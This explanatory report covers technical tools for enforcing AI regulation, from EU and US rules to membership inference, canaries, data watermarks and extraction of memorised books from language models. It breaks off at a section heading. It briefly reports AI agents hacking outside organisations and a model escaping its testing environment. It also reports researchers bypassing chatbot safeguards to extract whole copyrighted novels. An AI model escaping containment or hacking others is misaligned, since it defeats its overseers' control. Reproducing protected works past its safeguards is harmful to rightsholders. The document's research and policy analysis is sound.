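# Technical tools for enforcing AI regulation: checking training data, computing power, models and deployed systems

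## What do AI rules require regulators to check?

AI regulation requires the organisations that build AI models to describe the data they used, count the computing power they used, test for dangerous abilities and mark what their systems produce. Regulators need a way to check whether developers' statements about these things are true. Technical tools for enforcing AI regulation are methods from statistics, cryptography, chip design and machine learning that could make such checks possible. A few work today, and many exist only as prototypes or proposals.

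The developer here is the organisation that builds the model, and the regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules. An auditor is an outsider who examines the model for the developer, the regulator or the public.

### From dataset to product

Suppose a company wants to build a chatbot. It starts by collecting text. Programs called crawlers copy pages from the web, and the company adds licensed books, public datasets and perhaps conversations from its older products. Its engineers then filter out duplicates and junk to produce the final dataset.

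The company trains the model on the dataset in a data centre with thousands of specialised chips. Training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error a little. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights and some code make up the model. The work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOPs in a training run is the usual measure of how much computing power went into a model.

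A freshly trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the company fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example conversations. Anyone who has the weights can do this, so the model a customer uses may differ from the one the original developer tested. Finally, the company puts copies of the weights on chips that compute answers to users' questions. This is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The chatbot that people see also includes standing instructions, filters and an interface.

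Information is lost at each of these steps, which is a large part of why enforcement is hard. The file of weights does not list the documents used in training or record how much computing the chips did. Someone using a chat window can learn even less, since they cannot be sure which model is answering. Anyone who wants to check a claim about an early stage must either infer the answer from what survives at a later one or obtain records from the time, which the developer keeps.

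### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are used in a wide range of products. Their developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

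Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the training content, on a template that the Commission wrote. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what goes into it:

- the types of data and their rough quantity;
- all large public datasets, and a description of the private ones;
- the names of the crawlers and the period in which they collected data;
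- whether the developer trained on data from its own users;
- the top 10% of all the web domains it scraped (for small and medium-sized firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower).

The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets as well as to inform copyright holders. A novelist can learn that a developer scraped a large bookselling site, but not whether her novel was included. The owner of a small site outside the top 10% may learn nothing about that site. Early compliance was weak even by this standard. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that the leading commercial developers had offered only broad descriptions. By late August OpenAI said it was publishing summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Each summary is the developer's own declaration, and the public has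 no easy way to check it against the model.

Developers must also have a copyright policy, including a way to recognise and obey rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. A regulator can read this policy quickly, but needs to examine logs and datasets to check whether the crawlers followed it.

The heaviest duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer makes the initial calculation and can contest the presumption. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among these risks cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights,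 and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

The Commission has considerable powers on paper. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In extreme cases it "can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a Commission spokesman told reporters on 11 September (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

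The AI Office began with the mildest of these, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Such requests produce more statements from the developer. To check those statements, a regulator needs access to the model, or to the records and machines behind it, and skilled people to examine them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended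 at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Other duties concern output. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, deepfakes have had to carry a visible label, and content generated or altered by AI has needed machine-readable marks, which may be hidden statistical signals or signed information attached to the file. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine for companies, again €15 million or 3% of turnover. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the AI Office handles cases where one company provides both the model and the system that runs on it.

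The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those in education or migration control, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's press release gives both dates and also lists new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material.

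The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and a recital in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates that the Commission alone supervises those models. So the duties on training summaries, copyright policy, systemic risk and marking all apply in December 2026. The main exception is that developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a training summary.

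### What the United States requires

The United States had a compute threshold before the EU's took effect. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

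Several states have since turned to outside audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes 2026 laws that the group helped discuss. Illinois goes furthest. Its SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. California's laws focus on the auditors. SB 813 starts a process for setting audit standards, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has so far only told a legislative commission to study licensing.

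The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies and the administration agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor in place "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due and an independent board committee should have met to review compliance. "Monitor model safety" could mean almost anything, from reading a company's own test reports to examining the model's weights, and what an auditor can conclude depends heavily on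 which it means.

### Finding out and confirming

People use "audit" for two different jobs, assessment and verification. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), for example, puts assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under one heading. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) separates the two jobs, which helps when discussing enforcement. Assessment means evaluating a system, including its capabilities, risks and effects on society. Verification means checking whether a claim about the system is true.

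Training data illustrates the difference between assessment and verification. A regulator who suspects a developer of using pirated books may have only the model to examine. Finding out what it was trained on is assessment, and the most she can hope for is a partial list of works that were probably in the data. If the developer instead hands over a dataset and declares that it trained the model on this and nothing else, she has to check whether training on that dataset produced the model's weights. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives this check as a standard example of verification.

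Verification means checking an exact claim, that a developer trained a model on the declared dataset and nothing else. The "nothing else" part is hard to check because a model trained on the declared dataset plus a million undeclared books would still fit the declared dataset well. Even a successful check shows only that the declared dataset is the real one, and someone still has to look inside it for unlawful material.

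The legal duties divide along the same line. The regulator needs to verify claims such as a training summary or a FLOP total. Whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has to be assessed, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend are "notoriously difficult" to construct. Some of the information may not exist yet. In a Stanford researchers' index of developer disclosure, cited by Bucknall, developers averaged 89% on their models' capabilities, 47% on risks, 31% on mitigations and 15% on impacts. He suggests that the last figure may be low partly because developers have no good way of measuring impact, a problem that a disclosure law can do little to fix.

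### A map of the tools

Reuel and colleagues arrange the whole field in a grid. Its columns are four targets, which follow the path from dataset to product. Its rows are six capacities, meaning things that a regulator or someone else might need to be able to do. Four of the six look different at each stage:

| | Data | Compute | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Find problematic data; trace behaviour back to data | Classify what chips are doing | Evaluate models reliably and cheaply | Measure effects on the world |
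| **Access** | Let outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Provide computing resources | Let outsiders examine models | Open user logs to study |
| **Verification** | Confirm the training data | Confirm where chips are and what they ran | Confirm a model's properties and how it learned | Make audits verifiable; identify AI-generated content |
| **Security** | Stop training data from leaking out | Make hardware resist tampering; enforce limits on its use | Prevent theft of the model; remove what it has learned | Detect attacks; make models resist modification |

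The other two capacities apply to all four columns. Operationalisation means turning a legal requirement or ethical principle into a concrete procedure or standard. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI development and its effects are changing.

The grid is a catalogue of open problems. Its makers describe many of the tools as hypothetical and do not claim that anyone can build them. They also note that some of the goals conflict, such as giving outsiders wide access to a model and keeping it secure. Hardware that reveals large secret training runs could also be used to spy on legitimate users of the same chips. More broadly, the grid's makers warn against "techno-solutionism", the habit of relying on technical fixes for problems that are often about values, and write that even a complete set of tools would not solve AI governance.

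Compute thresholds, for example, depend on how engineers count the operations behind a model. Bucknall explains that engineers can propose several methods, each of which will bring a different set of models under the law. Policymakers must choose whether the law should cover a few models or many, and may then ask the engineers for a different method. Other disputes are about which situations the law covers. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from its testing environment, which even perfect logs of the escape would not resolve.

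### How good is a test?

Many of the tools return a score instead of a verdict, and researchers use two measures to report how far to trust it. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of six books a developer used in training, and has two tests that each give every book a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In this invented example the right answers are known:

| Book | In the training data? | Test 1 | Test 2 |
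|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | no | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| E | no | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| F | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The auditor picks a cut-off score and flags every book above it. With a cut-off of 0.55, Test 1 flags A, B and D. Of the three innocent books, only D is flagged, so the false-positive rate is 33%. This rate is always a share of the innocent cases, not of the flagged ones.

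The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen book from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen book from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each book from the training data with each book from outside it gives nine pairs. Test 1 ranks seven of them correctly, because A and B score higher than all three outside books and C scores higher than only F. Its AUC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. Test 2 also ranks seven pairs correctly, so it has the same AUC.

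But an auditor who must not accuse anyone falsely should prefer Test 1. With a cut-off just above 0.6, it flags A and B but no innocent books. Test 2 needs a cut-off above 0.8 to avoid flagging D, and it then flags only A. An AUC averages over all cut-offs, while enforcement usually depends on the strict ones.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong accusations than correct ones when most of the works tested were not used. Suppose a developer used 100 of a publisher's 10,000 books, and a test catches 80% of those with a false-positive rate of 5%. The test would correctly flag 80 books and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about six out of every seven accusations would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number of wrong accusations would fall to about ten, but a test that strict might not catch any of the 100 books the developer used.

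## Can statistical tests show that a work was in the training data?

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books will usually learn nothing about them from the developer's training summary. If she can query the model, she could instead try membership inference, which tests statistically whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers first used it to measure how much private information a model leaks, and it was later considered as a way to settle copyright disputes. It works poorly on ordinary web text. A more basic problem is that any score is hard to turn into proof, and copyright owners can get round this mainly by preparing before they publish.

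### How a model's loss can reveal training data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 1.61, 3.00 and 2.30, and the loss on the sentence is their average, 1.90.

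Training lowers this number for texts in the training data. If the sentence is one of them, training might raise the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss would fall to 1.41. One pass over a real text usually lowers the loss much less. Texts from the training data therefore tend to have a slightly lower loss than similar texts from outside it. The simplest test flags every text whose loss is below some cut-off.

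Texts differ far more in how predictable they are than in how much training on them changes that predictability. A standard copyright notice has a low loss on almost any model, and an experimental poem has a high one even if the developer trained on it, so a single cut-off would flag the notice and miss the poem. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the strongest tests instead check whether the loss is lower than expected for that particular item. This requires an estimate of what the loss would have been without training on the item.

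### Comparing the model with reference models

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, gets this estimate by brute force. The target is the model under examination, and the test has three steps:

1. Gather a large pool of texts that includes the disputed one. Train many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a different random half of the pool, so that about half of them train on the disputed text.
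2. Compute the disputed text's loss on every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from the models trained with the text, and another to the losses from the models trained without it.
3. Compute the text's loss on the target. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose the "with" models have an average loss of 2.90 on the text, the "without" models average 3.00, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the target's loss is 2.85, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it didn't. The tester flags the text if this ratio exceeds a cut-off chosen to limit false positives. Another version, which *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also describes, needs less computation because it trains only the "without" models and measures how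 unusual the target's loss would be among them.

For years nobody knew how well LiRA would work on language models, because training even one is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters (weights) on web text. In their main experiment, they used 128 reference models to attack each target. They trained every model in the usual way, with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter.

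| Parameters in the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model. The researchers had expected roughly the same score at every size and could not fully explain why the scores rose and fell. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA scored higher on the larger models. All of these models are very small by today's standards, and such an irregular pattern gives little basis for predicting the score on a frontier model.

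The test works much better when a model has trained on the same data more than once. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its whole dataset. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design twice on half of the data, using the same amount of computation, the AUC rose to 0.744. In a longer run with a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. But at the strictest cut-offs, the test did slightly worse after the second pass.

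The most confident results were also unreliable. In the experiment on the 140-million-parameter model, half of the texts were in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. If only one in a hundred texts had been in the training data, the same score cut-off would have produced about 40 wrong flags for each correct one. The result for a single text could also change with the random order in which the model was trained on its data. Longer texts and texts from late in training were easier to identify.

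Hayes and colleagues treat their results as a rough upper limit on how well tests that need less computation can perform. An outside auditor could not feasibly run LiRA itself, since she would need to train dozens of models like the target and know how the developer built it. Rita and colleagues try to avoid training these reference models by querying the target on items similar to the disputed one and using those scores instead. They report strong results, but only for image classifiers.

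### Why early tests looked better than they were

Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for much simpler tests, above the ceiling Hayes and colleagues found, because of how researchers chose the texts. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers sorted texts by date instead. In a popular benchmark called WikiMIA, the "training" texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the "outside" texts were articles from 2023 onwards, which were too new to be in the training data of the models under test.

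Old and new articles differ in much more than whether a developer used them. An article about the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 cannot date from 2016, and anyone can see this without a model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained simple classifiers on the texts alone. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's older articles with a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published test on that benchmark, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *CheckMIABench*. The published tests could therefore have scored well by detecting when articles were written rather than whether they were in the training data.

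A fair comparison needs training texts and outside texts that differ only by chance. Researchers can arrange this when they control the training. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and exam questions at random into the training data of a set of models built for studying memorisation. Wang and colleagues found a way to do it with existing open models. Developers shuffle their data before training, so if someone saves a copy of the model partway through, the texts already used and those still to come are random samples of the same material. On such samples from the Pythia models, whose training data is public, six published tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513 at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

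Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found a somewhat stronger signal. They tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose makers have published all of the training data, and matched the training and non-training texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by one of the oldest and simplest tests, which divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after ordinary file compression. On text from the main training stage, no test averaged more than 0.61.

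The exception was a set of school maths problems written specially for training and testing models. The eight better tests averaged 0.88 on these problems, and the compression test reached 0.99 on the largest model. The score for maths text from the web was only 0.57, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. The number of copies in the training data did not explain it either. A regulator could perhaps use such a test to check whether a developer had trained on a public exam, but it would be much less useful for detecting training on a newspaper.

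Shi and colleagues also removed the matching to see how much an unfair comparison distorts the results. Scores shifted by up to 0.42, some up and some down. On one collection of web pages, the AUC of the plain loss test rose by 0.29, while that of the compression test fell by 0.31. An auditor who knows that her comparison texts are unsuitable therefore cannot correct her result just by lowering it.

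### Tests that use only the model's answers

All these tests need the probability that the model assigns to each token, which is a form of grey-box access. A chat window gives only black-box access, where the user sends text and gets text back.

*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods that work under this restriction. The tester can hide a name in a passage and ask the model to fill it in, or show it the original passage alongside three paraphrases and ask which is the original. She can also give the beginning of a passage and ask for the rest, or ask the model to rank extracts by how likely they are to come from a named paper. On all six models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance. More advanced models got more answers right on both training texts and outside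 texts, which suggests that they could work out the answers without having memorised the texts.

These models are now old, and the team had to assume, based on dates, which texts the developers had used. If some of the older texts were never in the training data, even a good test would have scored badly on them.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The method gives the model the opening of a text, asks for many continuations, and measures how much of the real continuation appears in each one as matching runs of words. It typically keeps the best match. On WikiMIA it scored 0.62 to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, against 0.54 to 0.55 for the paraphrase method, and generating more continuations tended to improve the score. But WikiMIA is the benchmark with the date problem, as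 Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge, and they found the newer GPT-4o harder to test.

Rewording the training text weakens membership tests further, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*.

### Why a better test would not be enough

Someone may yet invent a much better test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it still could not prove that a developer used an ordinary published work. Their argument has four premises:

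1. A positive result is convincing only if the accuser can show that the test has a low false-positive rate.
2. The relevant rate is how often the test would flag this work if the developer had built the model in the same way but left the work out.
3. An outsider cannot measure that rate directly. She does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and could not afford to train large models again without the work.
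4. Her only substitute is to compare the work with texts that were equally likely to end up in the training data but did not. For an ordinary published work, no such set exists.

The first three premises are hard to dispute when an outsider faces a commercial developer. The fourth is less obvious, and Zhang and colleagues defend it by examining each candidate for comparison. Newer works are unsuitable because of the date problem. Works from just before and just after the model's cut-off date are more alike, but they help only with claims about that short period, and the official date may be wrong. The developer may also have copied a given site a year before the cut-off, so that none of the site's articles from the final month were in the training data.

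Unpublished drafts look more promising as a comparison, but they have two problems. Suppose a newspaper compares the model's loss on a published article with its loss on earlier drafts. The published version is usually more polished, which could itself lower the loss. More importantly, publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removes every extract from the Harry Potter books before training, the model will have a lower loss on the real text than on a copy with the name Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles are full of Harry Potter. The test would therefore flag a developer who had excluded the books.

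The argument concerns proof by an outsider. A regulator can instead demand the dataset and search it or, if the methods mature, require the developer to prove what it trained on. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions. A weak test might still help a regulator decide where to look, and Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference as a filter when someone will check the results by other means. With an AUC of around 0.6, though, the filter would save the regulator little work.

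### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues do accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as evidence that the work was in the training data (see the next section). They also recommend two methods for owners who are willing to plant something random in their work before publishing it.

One method uses a canary, a randomly chosen string. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings in the same format, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of a web page, where crawlers will copy it but readers won't notice it. The newspaper keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the published string, the newspaper's choice could not have affected the model, so that string has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

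More generally, if the owner draws one of N strings and counts a place in the top k as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. Accepting any place in the top ten would raise this limit to 1%. The newspaper needs no knowledge of the rest of the training data and does not have to train any reference models. The limit holds even if the model happens to favour some strings, because the draw was independent of the model. The strings that were not drawn therefore provide a fair comparison set, which ordinary works lack.

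The calculation works only if the draw is truly random and the string is meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. To convince a court, the newspaper would also have to show that it fixed the list and made the draw in advance, perhaps by depositing a sealed record with a third party. The test also requires access to the model's loss on each string, which a chat window does not provide.

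A test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 can still produce false positives if many people run it. If 1,000 newspapers each plant a canary and a developer uses none of their pages, about one newspaper will find its canary ranked first by luck. A newspaper can guard against this by planting two canaries from separate lists, because the chance that both rank first by luck is one in a million.

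A positive result shows that the string was in the training data, but not how it got there, since the developer may have copied the page from a site that republished it. A negative result shows very little, because a model may retain almost nothing of a string that appears once. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted canaries while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Strings of rare tokens left the strongest trace, and increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a few copies very late in fine-tuning can leave a stronger trace than many more copies earlier. A publisher can repeat a string across its pages but cannot control when the developer's software will reach them.

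Canaries also come too late for everything already published. A developer that copied a newspaper's archive in 2022 copied it without them.

### Watermarked training data

The other method that Zhang and colleagues recommend spreads the random signal, called a watermark, through the wording of the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the program that generates the text chooses green words slightly more often than chance. A model trained on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for the same words. The owner counts the green words in the model's output and calculates how likely such a count would be without the watermark. Because she chose the key at random, she can calculate the false-positive rate, as with a canary.

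Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this was possible when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. Five percent is a small share of a fine-tuning dataset, but no single publisher supplies that much of the text behind a large general-purpose model. The owner must also let a program influence the wording, which few novelists would accept. The method seems better suited to a company that wants to know whether its chatbot's answers were used to fine-tune a competitor's model.

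Bordt and Pawelczyk tested another kind of watermark, random noise added to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they could detect it more often than chance. But the noise must be added during training, so a publisher needs the developer's help to use this method. It might suit a developer that wants to keep track of its own data.

### Testing a whole dataset

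A publisher with thousands of works can pool the evidence from them, a method researchers call dataset inference. Suppose that training on a text lowers the model's loss on it by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too little to see in any one text. If the publisher compares 1,000 disputed texts with 1,000 equivalent texts that it never published, the difference in average loss will be about 2.2 times its standard error, which is suggestive. With 10,000 of each, the difference will be about seven times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

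However, pooling magnifies every difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. If the published texts are slightly more polished than the unpublished ones, and this lowers their loss by a tenth of a standard deviation, a comparison of 10,000 pairs will give the same overwhelming result even if the developer used none of the texts. The Harry Potter objection also applies here. Dataset inference is sound only if the owner chose at random which texts to publish and publishing them did not affect other pages the developer might have used.

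Most versions also need token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents one that does not, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the dataset, so it would be unsuitable for the case in the previous section, where a developer had used 100 of a publisher's 10,000 books. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another method, in which the tester fine-tunes the model on one part of the disputed dataset and then examines its output on the rest. This works only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. The paper reports good detection at a false-positive rate of 5%.

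## What does it prove when a model reproduces a protected work?

Membership tests look for faint traces of a work, but some models can reproduce long passages word for word. Researchers say a model has memorised a text when its weights encode that particular text closely enough to reconstruct it. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. The tester gives the model the opening of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the original.

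A long match between a model's output and a protected work is very strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. But most books yield no such match, even from models trained on them. Courts also disagree about what a match means in law. In the largest copyright settlement so far, the decisive evidence came from the developer's files.

### Why chance cannot explain a long match

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. The chance that it produces the original continuation is the product of the probabilities it gives each original token in turn.

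In the previous section, a model gave the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0005, so the model would write this sentence once in 2,000 attempts on average. Training raised the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which raised the product to 0.0036, or about one attempt in 280. Membership inference tries to detect small changes like this one. If the model had memorised the sentence and gave every token a probability of 0.99, the product would be 0.96.

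The contrast grows with the length of the passage. Testers commonly use an opening of 50 tokens and a continuation of another 50:

| Probability of each token | Chance of producing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 1,100 trillion |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. To reach that, the model must give the passage's tokens an average probability of about 87%, or a loss of 0.14. The four-token sentence still had a loss of 1.41 after training.

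The team also checked how often the test flags books that a model was not trained on. They ran it on Meta's Llama models with four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one, a novel, they found no passage with even a one in 1,000 trillion chance of being reproduced, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The date problem that spoiled earlier membership tests matters little here, because no plausible difference between old and new novels could explain such a large gap.

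### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. They picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and recorded how much of the text they could extract.

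Most of the books yielded little beyond the copyright notice, although the largest Llama 3 and 3.1 models often reproduced some passages. A few books were almost entirely extractable. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. For each model, it gives the share of each book made up of passages that the model had at least a 1% or at least a 50% chance of reproducing. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

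| Model | Harry Potter, 1% | Harry Potter, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Average memorisation rates hide differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of passages across Books3, a figure that a developer could cite to call memorisation rare. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the same model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

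Researchers do not fully understand why a model memorises one book and not another. Larger models generally memorise more, and popular books are more likely to be memorised, probably because parts of them appear many times in the training data. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training.

### Commercial chatbots

Cooper and colleagues could compute exact probabilities because they had the weights. Commercial chatbots usually return only text, and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted works. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether extraction still works under these conditions. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover books from four commercial models, counting only long passages that matched the original nearly word for word.

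The researchers' best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of three other books, one still in copyright and two older ones that are not. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, but the researchers had to bypass those of Claude and GPT-4.1.

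These results are for particular books and settings, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models. They tried eleven books in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The models are also old now. But the study shows that a developer's safeguards could fail to stop a model from reproducing a whole novel.

### Counting near matches

Exact matching misses a continuation that differs from the original by a single comma. In a later paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation. Two slightly altered versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of getting the passage nearly word for word was at least 35.8%.

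Nobody can add up every near match this way, because there are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens out of 50. Running the model repeatedly and counting the near matches could take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The new method follows only the most likely continuations and adds up those close enough to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the true total and takes about as much computation as 20 attempts.

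On Wikipedia text, the method found that 2.57% of passages were extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% when only exact matches counted. Some passages that the model had no chance of reproducing exactly had a more than 85% chance of being reproduced nearly exactly. The figures for the 200 books count only exact matches, so they are probably too low.

### What a match leaves open

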